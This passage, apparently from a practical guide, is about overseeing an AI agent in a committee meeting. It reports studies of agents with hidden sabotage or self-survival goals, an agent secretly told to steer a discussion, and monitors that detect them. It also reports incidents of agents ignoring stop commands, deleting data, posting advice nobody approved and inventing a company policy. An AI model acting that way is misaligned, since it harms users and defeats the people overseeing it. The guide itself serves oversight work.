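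Ruth can't use this measure herself, because meeting software doesn't show her the probabilities. The measure could also miss a misreading. If the reference model interprets "help the committee reach agreement" the same way as the agent, both will favour an equal split and the divergence will be close to zero.

### What a reminder should say

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared different reminders in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend, also played by a model, about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated how strongly the student showed 18 typical behaviours, for a total between 0 and 54. Without reminders, the average total fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end.

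The researchers sent some reminders on a fixed schedule and others only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value. The table shows how much each kind slowed the decline.

| Reminder | Fixed schedule | Sent after a detected change |
|---|---|---|
| Two general sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22% | 27% |
| The full description of the persona again | 35% | 38% |
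| A new instruction about the behaviours that had changed | Not tested | 87% |

Monitoring helped when it was used to tailor the content of the reminders. Another model received the latest messages and a list of behaviours that had become too weak or too strong, then wrote two to four sentences of correction. Using monitoring only to decide when to send reminders did not help significantly. Such a monitor can act only after the model has drifted, and it sent reminders at least as often as the fixed schedule did.

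However, the 87% may overstate how well this method works. The model that wrote the corrections used the same ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so it could correct the student on exactly the items being measured. Even with this help, the average score fell from 26.6 to 18.9.

Neither experiment studied meetings or included human participants. Copying Leins and colleagues' monitor directly would also be a problem, because its target was the student's own behaviour in the first four turns. If an agent had misread its assignment from the start, the monitor would help it stick to the misreading. Ruth's monitor should instead compare the agent's behaviour with the written assignment.

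A reminder such as "Remember your role" would be easy to automate but probably weak. A better one would be: "You have mentioned an equal split three times, and your assignment forbids proposals. Leave amounts alone and ask Tomas what he knows about the hall roof." This also works for binding drift, because it specifies which roof the agent should ask about.

### What other participants notice

Ruth might hope that another member would spot the problem. People are poor at telling which teammates are AI, and judging an agent's goal may well be harder. Agents have also done badly at judging each other's goals. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, had eight agents play Werewolf, in which a village team tries to find two hidden werewolves. In some games, the researchers changed one player's goal to either its own survival or its team's defeat, without the others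 knowing.

Twice in each game day, the researchers asked every player whether anyone was pursuing a goal that did not belong to their role. More than 90% of the time, the players whose own goals were unchanged answered that nobody was. This held for every model, role and altered goal the researchers tested.

The altered goals lowered the village's win rate, which was normally about 71%. When one villager cared only about surviving, the rate fell by an average of about 14 percentage points, though most of the individual drops could have been chance. When a villager worked for the village's defeat, the drop was statistically significant for every village role.

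The players' public statements resembled those of players with ordinary goals, and how often they spoke showed no consistent pattern. Their private choices changed much more. The Doctor, for example, can protect one player each night. When Qwen 3.5 played this role, it protected itself 5.7% of the time normally and 38% of the time when its goal was only to survive. For an agent in a meeting, the equivalent evidence would be whom it called on, what it sent privately and which documents it opened. Ruth should be able to see a log of these, since the transcript may look ordinary.

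The game was a hard test because players already expected the werewolves to lie and had to look for a different kind of deception. They also didn't know how often the researchers had altered somebody's goal, so a player who assumed this was rare could reasonably answer "nobody" unless the evidence was strong.

### A language model as moderator

A dedicated monitor may be better at detecting a wrong goal than a participant who is busy with the discussion. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, tested this on records of 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, who played 25 rounds of a trivia game. The assistant was helpful for the first 10 rounds, then tried to harm the team's results in the last 15. It only suggested answers and never wrote in the chat.

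A language model acting as moderator read the people's chat, everyone's choices, and how much weight each person gave to the others' opinions. It then had to classify the assistant as malicious or not.

| What the moderator saw | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 rounds at a time | 82.0% correct with o3, 81.2% with GPT-4.1, 51.2% with GPT-4o |
| 5 rounds at a time | 82.4% correct with o3, 79.4% with GPT-4.1 |
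| 1 round, without extra training | Every model classified every round as harmless |
| 1 round, with GPT-4.1-mini trained on 50 examples | Caught all malicious rounds, with false alarms in about 18% of the others |

Half of the 5- and 10-round samples were malicious, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Musaffar and colleagues also tried classifying an assistant as malicious only after several flagged rounds. Requiring three flags worked best, with about 78% accuracy.

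A fixed limit of three flags would be risky in a long meeting. If false alarms occurred independently in 18% of rounds, an honest assistant would collect at least three flags within 10 rounds about a quarter of the time, and within 25 rounds about 85% of the time. This problem couldn't appear in the experiment because every assistant in the data eventually turned against its team. A monitor should therefore count only recent flags, such as those from the last ten minutes.

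The moderator also received the correct option for each trivia round, according to the instructions printed in the paper. It could therefore tell when the assistant had suggested a wrong answer, even though it didn't see the questions. Ruth's moderator would lack this advantage because there is no correct answer to how to divide $60,000.

### Why an honest misreading can look different

Both detection studies looked for agents with a reason to hide their goals. An agent that has misread its assignment has no such reason, so it will probably pursue the wrong goal openly and consistently from its first message. A saboteur may be useful at first, as the trivia assistant was, and behave differently when it expects someone to check. Repeating the same proposal in front of everyone therefore suggests misreading more than sabotage, while a mismatch between what an agent says and what it does privately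 is more worrying.

A monitor that looks for bad intentions may still miss an honest misreading of the assignment. Musaffar and colleagues told their moderator to classify an assistant as normal if it was genuinely trying to help, even if it was sometimes wrong. By that definition, an agent that sincerely promotes an equal split is normal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026), however, includes mistakes among the things a monitor should detect, along with unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. Ruth's monitor should therefore check which line of the assignment, if any, the agent's latest message contradicts, rather than whether the agent means well.

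### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that an agent misreads its assignment in 2% of meetings, and that a monitor catches 90% of these cases but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other meetings. In 1,000 meetings, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has misread its assignment | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Agent has the right goal | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

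Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are correct. The monitor is fairly accurate, but sound agents are so much more common than misreading ones that the 5% of sound agents it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of misreading agents it correctly flags. If misreadings occurred in 10% of meetings, two thirds of the alarms would be correct.

Becker and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a model compare the group's answers before and after a round to decide whether the debate was drifting. The detector caught 57% of the drifting cases and wrongly flagged only 8% of the others, but just 15% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 2.4% of the cases were drifting, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been nearly 98% accurate, compared with 91% for theirs.

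The trivia moderator's alarms would also be less reliable if malicious assistants were rare. If o3 were right 82% of the time about both malicious and harmless assistants, and only 2% of assistants were malicious, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be correct.

The 2% and 90% in the example are assumptions, since nobody has measured either for agents in meetings. The catch rate may fall as models change, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

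### What an alarm should trigger

With 49 false alarms for every 18 true ones, an automatic response affects about 2.7 agents with the right goal for each agent that has misread its goal. The response is worthwhile only if its benefit after a true alarm is more than 2.7 times its harm after a false one. Removing the agent may fail this test, because the committee would lose its timekeeper needlessly nearly three times for each real problem, and might also stop trusting the monitor.

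Asking the agent about its goal is easily worth the time. Suppose an alarm leads Ruth to spend 15 seconds asking the agent what result it is working towards, which should expose an honest misreading. On average, she would ask 3.7 agents for each misreading she found, which would take less than a minute. If the committee is about to vote, it should wait for the answer, because a 15-second delay matters little compared with dividing $60,000 badly.

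A second check can justify a stronger response to an alarm. If it is as accurate as the monitor and its errors are independent of the monitor's, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 true alarms and only 2 or 3 of the 49 false ones, so about 87% of the confirmed alarms will be right. However, requiring both checks to agree means missing about 4 of the 20 misreading agents, while the monitor alone misses 2.

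Running the same monitor on the same transcript again would not provide this independence, because the monitor would probably repeat its mistakes. The agent's own answer and the log of its private actions are both a different kind of evidence. Ruth should check the log even if the answer sounds right, in case of sabotage. Nobody has measured how accurate these checks are, so 87% only illustrates what a good second check could achieve.

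The monitor should send its alarm only to Ruth, quoting the agent's message and the line of the assignment that the message seems to contradict. If alarms went to the whole group, the 73% that are false could lead members to dismiss useful remarks from an agent with the right goal, or to ignore the next alarm.

Ruth needs less caution when the agent breaks an explicit limit. If it proposes $20,000 for each project, she doesn't have to work out what its goal is or how often such agents fail. She can check in the transcript that nobody else made the proposal, then immediately stop or correct the agent.

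## Giving people the means to silence, correct or remove the agent

Ruth can stop an agent that proposes an equal split only if the meeting software lets her and she is willing to do so in front of the others. The professionals who built agents out of Lego asked for an off switch, but people who have one often don't use it.

### Six controls, from light to heavy

Ruth could set up these controls before the committee meets:

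| Control | How it works | Who may use it | What it costs the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Before acting on a member's behalf, the agent privately asks that member a yes-or-no question | The member concerned | A few seconds of one person's attention |
| Speak only when invited | The agent raises a hand and waits, as Jarvis did | Any member may invite it | Delay, and some useful remarks that nobody hears |
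| Private channel | The agent writes to one person instead of the group | The person it writes to | The others can't check what it tells that person |
| Mute | Software blocks the agent's voice and messages for five minutes | Any member, without giving a reason | The agent can't keep time or correct an error |
| Correct the record | Someone strikes a message from the minutes and from the text the agent receives | Any member may ask, and someone other than the agent's principal decides | About half a minute of everyone's time |
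| Remove | Software disconnects the agent and ends its access to the call, the transcript and the documents | Any two members | The committee loses its timekeeper for the rest of the meeting |

Pressing a mute button takes a second, but discussing whether to press it takes longer. If four people discuss it for 30 seconds, they spend two person-minutes, as much as they would spend listening to three ten-second remarks from the agent. Sitting through any one remark therefore takes less time than discussing whether to mute the agent. But if the agent speaks every 90 seconds for the last 18 minutes of the meeting, its 12 remarks take up eight person-minutes.

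### At the table, beside it or in a private room

In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people use such controls. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners joined a video call with Lisa, a talking agent built on GPT-4o. The pairs played consultants to a fictional school and held three discussions of 12 to 15 minutes, about pizzas for a school celebration, a course on global citizenship, and the layout of a school on Mars. Each person started with a preference. Without the participants' knowledge, Lisa also had a preference and instructions to nudge the pair subtly towards it.

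Each pair tried three arrangements, one per discussion:

- At the table, Lisa appeared alongside the participants at the same size. It could speak after three seconds of silence, or raise a hand with an audible ping. The participants had no button to control it, though the software cut its audio if they talked over it.
- Beside the table, Lisa appeared smaller and could only raise a hand, silently, until a participant pressed a button to invite it in. Either participant could send it out again at any time.
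- In the private rooms, each participant could leave the shared call and talk to Lisa alone. Lisa could not hear the shared discussion or the other private room.

At the table, people managed the agent by talking to it. One told it to "Hold your horses". But they rarely ignored it completely. They often invited it to speak once they had finished a thought, turned to it when the conversation lapsed, and asked it to check things they had already agreed on, which gave it more chances to promote its preference. They contradicted it, sometimes together, but admitted holding back more than they would have liked. One feared being judged by the partner who was watching. Another said that the AI doesn't care how people treat it, but other people still affect how one behaves towards it.

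When the agent, Lisa, waited beside the table, participants could invite it in and send it out again, but they rarely sent it out. Most invited Lisa in sooner than they had intended, often because they were curious about its raised hand. Most pairs then kept it at the table for the whole discussion, even when they were visibly frustrated. One person said that sending it out "didn't really feel worth it". Another sent it out but relented when their partner asked, "Why'd you kick her out?" Some people who already agreed with their partner kept arguing with Lisa for several turns before removing it. Even so, more participants ranked this arrangement first than either of the others.

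In the private rooms, people talked to Lisa without an audience. Those who disagreed with it left, but people were also less critical of what it told them, because it usually began by praising their idea. One pair had agreed to base the citizenship course on cultural experiences. In private, one of them suggested a Japanese tea ceremony to Lisa, which proposed linking it to trade routes and resources. The other partner liked this, and trade shaped the rest of the conversation. The focus on trade also suited Lisa's hidden preference for a course that presents humanity as one interconnected group.

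Participants also used the private rooms to win arguments. In one pair, both people asked Lisa for help defeating the other's case. Other participants reported only the parts of its answers that supported them. If Omar and Tomas could each consult the committee's agent privately, both might claim afterwards that the agent supported them. Ruth can discourage this by letting everyone read the private exchanges afterwards. Johnson and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that software should leave visible traces of such exchanges.

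The study had no discussions without Lisa, so it can't show whether the agent made the recommendations worse. Participants' ratings of its influence did not differ significantly between the arrangements. Lisa's position on the screen and the participants' control over the agent changed together, so it is impossible to tell which mattered more. In a pair, sending the agent out can mean overruling the only other person present. A member of a committee of four might find an ally, but would also be doing it in front of more people.

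### An agent that asks before it acts

Asking first is the lightest control in the table. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 68 people in 12 groups. Each group had a randomly chosen host and 30 minutes to rank items for surviving at sea. Seven groups also had a "virtual co-host", a program that followed fixed rules and measured how long each person spoke.

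Partway through the meeting, the co-host privately asked the quieter members whether they had felt able to express themselves, whether anyone's behaviour had inhibited them, and whether they had advice for the host. If an answer pointed to a problem, it privately sent the host suggestions and a chart of speaking times. If a member's behaviour was part of the problem, the co-host also wrote to whoever had talked the most.

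All but one of the quiet members the researchers interviewed preferred a co-host that asks before intervening. They worried that it might misjudge how they felt and then act on the mistake. Even when the interviewer told them to imagine that it could read their feelings perfectly, they still wanted it to ask, because they wanted to make the decision themselves. Of the 17 people who received the questions, only four found the co-host distracting. But just seven answered all three questions, and only one of those seven wrote any advice for the host, so an agent should probably ask only one yes-or-no question.

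The co-host's criticism had much less effect. Two of the three most talkative members missed all its messages. The third read that they might be talking too much and concluded that they were being fair to everyone. A quiet member of the same meeting was frustrated at how little time people left for discussion. All four hosts who received criticism looked at it but didn't feel they had to act on it. One of them, who did 69% of the talking and finished the meeting in about 13 minutes, said a silent member would have spoken up if they'd had something to say.

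Houtti and colleagues think people explained the criticism away because an AI exerts little social pressure. This is plausible, but some of the hosts may have been right to dismiss it. In the first five groups with a co-host, the members' answers triggered criticism only twice, and one of those times a member had given the wrong answer by mistake. The researchers then triggered it themselves in two more groups, regardless of how the quiet members had answered. One member who had spoken for only ten seconds when the criticism went out later said they had not needed to add anything.

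### Stopping a bad agent without losing a good one

Letting people dismiss an agent's messages protects a group from a bad agent, but it also lets the group ignore a good one. Suppose the agent sends Ruth a private note at minute 20 saying that nobody has discussed the condition of the roof. If she believes she is running the meeting well, she can dismiss the note as easily as the hosts dismissed theirs, but she needs that option in case the note is nonsense.

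The number of people who must agree to use a control affects whether a group is more likely to restrict a useful agent or fail to restrict a harmful one. Suppose each member of a four-person group independently wants to mute a useful agent 10% of the time and a harmful one 50% of the time.

| Members needed to mute the agent | Chance of muting a useful agent | Chance of muting a harmful agent |
|---|---|---|
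| One | 34% | 94% |
| Two | 5% | 69% |
| Three | 0.4% | 31% |

The percentages are invented, and real members influence one another, but the pattern supports different rules for different controls. One member should be enough to mute the agent, because a mistaken mute lasts only five minutes. Removal lasts for the rest of the meeting, so it should require two members.

Members may also have selfish reasons to silence an agent. Omar wants $30,000 for the playground and only $10,000 for the roof, so he gains if the agent stops asking how long the roof will last. One safeguard is to let a muted agent leave one written question, which the software shows to everybody before the vote. The question can have at most 25 words and can't include any amounts. A harmful agent could misuse this too, but it can do less damage with one question than if it could keep speaking.

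For private notes, Houtti and colleagues suggest telling people that a message will become public if they don't act on it. Ruth could have three minutes to reply "done", or "no" with a reason, before the agent raises its hand to the whole committee. She could still refuse, but Tomas could read her reason later. Houtti and colleagues also suggest making clear that the agent is passing on a real person's view. That would give the note more weight, but in a committee of four, everyone would guess who had complained. Neither idea has been tested yet.

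### When a stop command fails

A control can also fail because the agent doesn't stop. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents in which something went wrong between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then removed duplicates and checked the remaining 950 candidates against the original news reports.

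Two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups more than 16 times, arriving at 12 types of failure. They then independently coded 139 incidents and agreed well (kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for the types). When they checked a random 280 of the records their search had passed over, they found 23 more relevant incidents, none of which required a new type. At that rate the search missed about 230 in total, so the collection holds roughly three quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

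The researchers classed an incident as low autonomy if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high autonomy if the agent made and carried out decisions by itself between the times a person was involved. Five of the types directly concern stopping or correcting an agent. One incident can count under several types.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
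|---|---|---|
| Unclear role: people don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely intervention: people can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to stop the agent, or to bring in a human, doesn't restore control | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
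| No effective repair: people can't undo or correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

These numbers come from press reports and don't measure how often agents fail. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent. But the rise from 1% to 22% is large and has a simple explanation, since an agent that works alone can finish before anyone reacts. For example, one coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

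The other failures take different forms at the two levels. When a chatbot falsely claims to be a licensed therapist, it misleads the person talking to it. When the support agent of Cursor, a coding tool, signed itself "Sam" and invented a company policy, customers took the policy as official, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Members of Ruth's committee could similarly mistake a message from "Ruth's agent" for a ruling from the chair.

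Undetected errors spread further when an agent's output goes straight into use. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references, which an academic caught after publication. Lovable, an agent that builds websites, wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and more than 170 applications went live with it.

Telling an agent to stop does not always work. Users of the companion chatbot Replika complained that it continued its sexual advances after they had rejected them. An agent with more autonomy can also keep taking actions. A director of alignment at Meta saw an agent running on OpenClaw start to delete her email and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 messages.

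Wang and colleagues observe that a prohibition in a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. Ruth's assignment lets any member say "be quiet", but a spoken request has the same weakness. At HurumoAI, any message telling the agents to stop could set off more replies. The mute button should therefore act on the software that carries the agent's messages, so it works whatever the model generates. Johnson and colleagues' platform did this when it cut Lisa's audio.

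Muting an agent doesn't stop it from listening or working. Lisa could still follow the discussion from beside the table. To remove an agent, the software must also cut off its access to the transcript and end any background tasks.

None of the 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests, so the collection is a weaker guide to meetings of rival delegates than to meetings with a single facilitator.

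### Wrong advice on a company forum

In March 2026, an agent at Meta caused a security incident just by posting a message. According to The Information, which saw internal communications and an incident report, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval.

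The advice was wrong, and another employee followed it. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that for almost two hours, engineers had access to company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that "no user data was mishandled".

Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, that a footer identified it as automated, and that the employee's reply showed they knew this. The spokesperson also argued that the engineer who acted on the advice could have prevented the incident by checking it first. That is fair, but it means that a label and a lack of technical powers were not enough to make the agent safe. Requiring the first engineer to approve the answer would have added another chance to catch the mistake, though that engineer might have missed it too.

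Removing the agent after it had posted would not have helped, because its advice would have stayed on the forum for others to follow. Somebody had to correct the post itself. Unapproved messages have continued at Meta. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal complaints that Muse, the company's consumer agent, sent employees unrequested messages, including other people's bank balances.

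### A stop procedure for the committee

Ruth should agree the procedure with the others before the meeting, so that nobody has to justify using it. They should also test the mute button from a phone while the agent is talking.

1. Any member presses mute or says "pause the agent", in which case whoever is nearest the button presses it. Nobody asks why.
2. Lena compares the agent's last few messages with its assignment. Ruth added the agent, so she should not be the one to judge it. If Lena finds no breach and no error, the discussion continues and the mute ends after five minutes.
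3. If Lena does find a problem, she strikes any division of the money that the agent proposed, any claim that the committee has agreed, and any summary that misstates someone's view. Facts stay if a member has checked the source. Members' own remarks stay too, but anyone who relied on a struck message may withdraw what they said. The software keeps an unaltered copy in a separate log.
4. Ruth returns to the last question that was open before the first struck message, and puts it to the members without repeating the agent's figures. If members have written down amounts since that message, they fill in the form again privately.
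5. The agent comes back with a one-sentence correction to its assignment, unless two members want it removed. After a second breach it leaves for good, and Omar keeps time on his phone.

If the agent is a delegate, removing it also silences the person it represents, so Ruth should send that person the struck messages along with the provisional division.

Suppose the agent remarks at minute 22 that everyone seems to support an equal split, and Omar mutes it. Lena's question prompted the remark, but the assignment lets the agent sum up only if Ruth asks, and Tomas has not supported anything. Lena strikes the message. Ruth goes back to the question of what each member knows about the three projects, and asks Tomas first. This takes about two minutes, so the committee still has 16 minutes left when Tomas mentions the builder.

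## Measuring whether the agent changed the outcome

Suppose the committee has voted, and Ruth wants to know whether the agent changed how the members divided the $60,000. She can't tell from how satisfied they were or how closely they agreed, although those are the easiest things to check.

### What satisfaction and agreement miss

In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, participants' ratings did not match the groups' results. AI facilitators raised the share of correct unanimous votes from about a third to over half, yet people with and without a facilitator gave similar answers when asked how well the discussion had flowed and whether the group had pooled its information. People also rated the shared facilitator above the private one on seven of eight questions, although both led to the same number of correct votes.

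Agreement measures how close the members' positions are to one another, but not what those positions are. In the charity experiment, facilitators left agreement roughly unchanged while one charity's share fell by up to 5.5 percentage points. The same could happen in the committee. Suppose each member privately writes down a division before and after the discussion, and the same meeting could somehow be held twice, once with the agent and once without.

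| Average of the four private divisions | Playground | Youth club | Roof | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | $17,500 | $25,000 | $17,500 | $16,700 |
| Afterwards, without the agent | $16,250 | $20,000 | $23,750 | $2,500 |
| Afterwards, with the agent | $16,250 | $30,000 | $13,750 | $2,500 |

Disagreement here is the amount one member would have to move between projects to match another member's division, averaged over the six pairs. Within each version of the meeting, Ruth, Tomas and Lena finish with identical divisions, and Omar's differs from theirs only by giving $5,000 less to the roof and $5,000 more to the playground. Disagreement is therefore the same in both versions, and all four members may be equally pleased, even though the agent has moved $10,000 from the roof to the youth club.

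### Four things to record

Parisi and colleagues recommend judging outcomes, the distribution of decisions, the process and people's perceptions separately. For the committee, the record could look like this:

| Measure | What it covers | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality or agreement | Whether the group found the right answer or used what its members knew, and how close they ended up | Sealed notes of what each member knows, checked against the transcript, and the gap between private divisions |
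| Distribution of decisions | Where the money went | Private divisions before and after the discussion, project by project |
| Process | Turns, words, speaking time, and whose ideas survived | The transcript, with a note of who first raised each fact and figure in the final decision |
| Perception | Whether members felt heard, and what they thought of the agent | A short private form, filled in before members discuss the meeting with one another |

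A budget has no correct answer to check the committee's decision against, but the sealed notes show what members knew before the meeting. If Tomas writes "a builder told me the roof may not last the winter" and nobody mentions it in the meeting, the committee has decided without information one of its members had. Writing the note may also remind Tomas to speak, so members should write one before every meeting, whether or not the agent attends.

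A third private division of the money, between the sharing of facts and the discussion of amounts, would show when the division changed. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also recorded opinions at three points. Its 1,173 participants read about a policy, then spent seven minutes answering an AI's questions about their reasoning, writing about it alone, or watching an unrelated video. They then discussed the policy in groups of three. They gave their opinion on a seven-point scale at the start, after the seven minutes and after the discussion.

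By the end, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount (0.73 to 0.79 points) and in the same direction on average. The AI had only made some of the change happen earlier. Before the discussion, its users had moved 0.42 points, compared with 0.24 for those who watched the video. If Li and colleagues had stopped measuring then, they would have overestimated the AI's effect on opinions. They conclude that it did not systematically steer people. That is reasonable for these three policies, but averages could still hide opposite effects on different people.

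To describe how the groups deliberated, Córdova and colleagues hand-coded 3,655 messages by function, such as asking for information, supplying it or agreeing to a choice. Two people independently coded 22% of the transcripts and agreed fairly well (kappas of 0.66 to 0.79). Groups with a facilitator sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing to a choice, a difference that neither the final votes nor the ratings could have shown.

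### Why one meeting can't prove steering

Ruth will see only one of the two meetings in the first table. If the agent attends, she will know that the youth club's average rose from $25,000 to $30,000 during the discussion, but not that it would have fallen to $20,000 without the agent. For all she knows, the average rose because Lena argued well.

People change their minds even without an AI. In Li and colleagues' study, those who had watched the video moved 0.70 points during a discussion without an AI. The video had nothing to do with the policy, yet 17% of them changed their answer between watching it and starting the discussion. Part of any change in Ruth's forms will be noise of this kind.

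The transcript can prove that the agent broke its assignment, for instance by proposing a figure. If members adopted that figure a minute later, it is also plausible that the agent steered them. But to estimate how much money the agent moved, Ruth would have to compare many meetings with and without it.

### How many groups are enough

Parisi and colleagues calculated the number of groups they needed with a standard formula:

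G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

- G is the number of groups (not people), rounded up.
- z₁ depends on the significance level. It is 1.960 for a single two-sided test at 5%. To allow for several comparisons, Parisi and colleagues divided the 5% by their number, which raises z₁.
- z₂ depends on the power, the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For the usual 80%, it is 0.842.
- d is the size of the effect: the average difference between two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of that difference from group to group.

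| | First charity experiment | Second charity experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 3 | 2 |
| z₁ + z₂ | 2.394 + 0.842 | 2.241 + 0.842 |
| d | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Groups needed | 86 | 264 |
| Groups that finished | 68 | 225 |
| Power with the groups that finished | 69% | 73% |

The researchers recruited enough people for 86 and 265 groups, but they had to exclude a whole group whenever one member dropped out. A similar study should therefore recruit about a quarter more groups than the formula gives. Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of groups needed, because d is squared in the formula.

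These numbers were for detecting a change in agreement. The formula also assumes that every group tries both conditions, but each group discussed a given charity only once. Comparing separate groups requires twice as many groups in each condition, with d measured against the spread between groups. A study can therefore be large enough to measure agreement but too small to measure steering.

### What to do with ten meetings a year

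An organisation that holds ten meetings a year could use the agent in five of them. By the same formula, an effect would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations for the organisation to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or slightly more given the tiny sample. If the youth club's share has a standard deviation of $8,000 between meetings, the agent would have to shift it by about $14,000. The $10,000 shift in the example would probably go undetected.

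Alternating is still worthwhile if the organisation decides beforehand what to measure. Ten meetings will cover different subjects, so the measure has to apply to all of them. Ruth, who suspects that her agent favours equal splits, could score each division by the share of the money that would have to move to make it equal.

The order of the meetings matters too. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* points out that ten purely random assignments can produce five of one condition followed by five of the other. Anything else that changed halfway through the year would then look like an effect of the agent. Strict alternation, with a coin toss to decide which condition goes first, avoids this but allows only two orders, and swapping them just reverses the sign of the difference. As *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments* (2013) explains,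 a randomisation test on such a design always gives a p-value of 1.

A workable compromise is to draw one order at random from the 194 that have five meetings of each kind and no more than three of the same kind in a row. After the tenth meeting, Ruth calculates the average difference between meetings with and without the agent, then recalculates it for each of the other orders. The p-value is the share of all 194 orders that give a difference at least as large as the real one in either direction. If all five meetings with the agent ended closer to an equal split than any of the others, only the real order and the one that swaps the two kinds of meeting would give a difference that large, so the p-value would be 2/194, or about 1%. According to *Inference with few treated units* (2025), such tests are exact even in small samples if one knows how the assignment was made.

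Technology companies run similar tests, called switchback experiments, which randomly switch one market or service between two treatments. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) addresses their main weakness, that one period's treatment can affect the next. If the agent's questions teach members to ask Tomas what he knows, they may keep asking him in the next meeting without the agent, and the agent will seem to make less difference than it does. Longer blocks of the same condition would reduce this carryover. But successive meetings tend to resemble one another, which makes effects harder to detect, and *N-of-1 Trials in Healthcare* reports simulations in which switching more often reduced this problem. Ruth has only ten meetings, so she can't use long blocks and also switch often.

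Ruth can also replay old transcripts. Liu and colleagues compared their GUIDE facilitator with the earlier ones at 736 saved moments from recorded conversations, and their judge model chose GUIDE's response 61.4% of the time. But in live groups, GUIDE did not significantly improve what the groups achieved. A replay shows what an agent would post at a given moment but not how people would respond, and the tests of CAPA had the same weakness. Replays are therefore better for finding bias in the agent than for measuring its effect on the group. For example, Ruth could give the agent the same transcript twenty times, then twenty times more with "youth club" and "playground" swapped throughout. If the agent repeats the larger figure more often when it belongs to the youth club, it is treating the projects differently.

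The third option is blind review. Someone outside the committee reads the available facts, the decision and the reasons for it, without knowing whether the agent was present, and judges how well the reasons support the decision. The reviewer should not see the full transcript, since the agent's style would reveal its presence. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of medical research, found that assessors probably overestimate a treatment's benefits when they know which patients received it. The evidence for this was rated as moderate certainty where blinded and unblinded assessors could be compared within the same trial, and low certainty otherwise.

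Software that counts facts or speaking turns needs a similar check, done separately for meetings with and without the agent. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) used GPT-4o to count the facts in simulated discussions, and a research assistant recounted some of the discussions without knowing their condition. In five discussions among copies of one model, GPT-4o's count was higher by an average of only 0.2 facts. But it had counted two facts too many in total across the three groups without a facilitator, and one too few across the two groups with one. These errors understated the facilitator's effect by 1.17 facts per group, when the effect in the human experiment was 2.9. The sample is tiny, but it shows that errors can nearly cancel overall and still distort the comparison between groups with and without a facilitator.

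### Rehearsing with simulated people

Since real meetings are scarce, Ruth might have language models play Omar, Lena, Tomas and herself, and run the meeting a thousand times. This would give her enough groups for the formula, but only if the simulated members reacted as the real ones do.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. GPT-6-sol first answered eight policy questions from national surveys for each of 640 invented Korean profiles. Within demographic groups, its answers differed from those of real people by an average of 29 percentage points. Where the survey showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons. None of the other models matched the survey's direction in more than half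 of these comparisons.

The simulated people then debated in groups of six. They replied to one another and gave reasons for both sides, and 35 to 50% of them changed position. Much of this change did not depend on what other participants said. When Jang and colleagues repeated the debates with each agent seeing only its own earlier messages, the groups finished in nearly the same place for five of the six models. For Ruth, this undermines the whole exercise, because steering is a change that one participant causes in the others.

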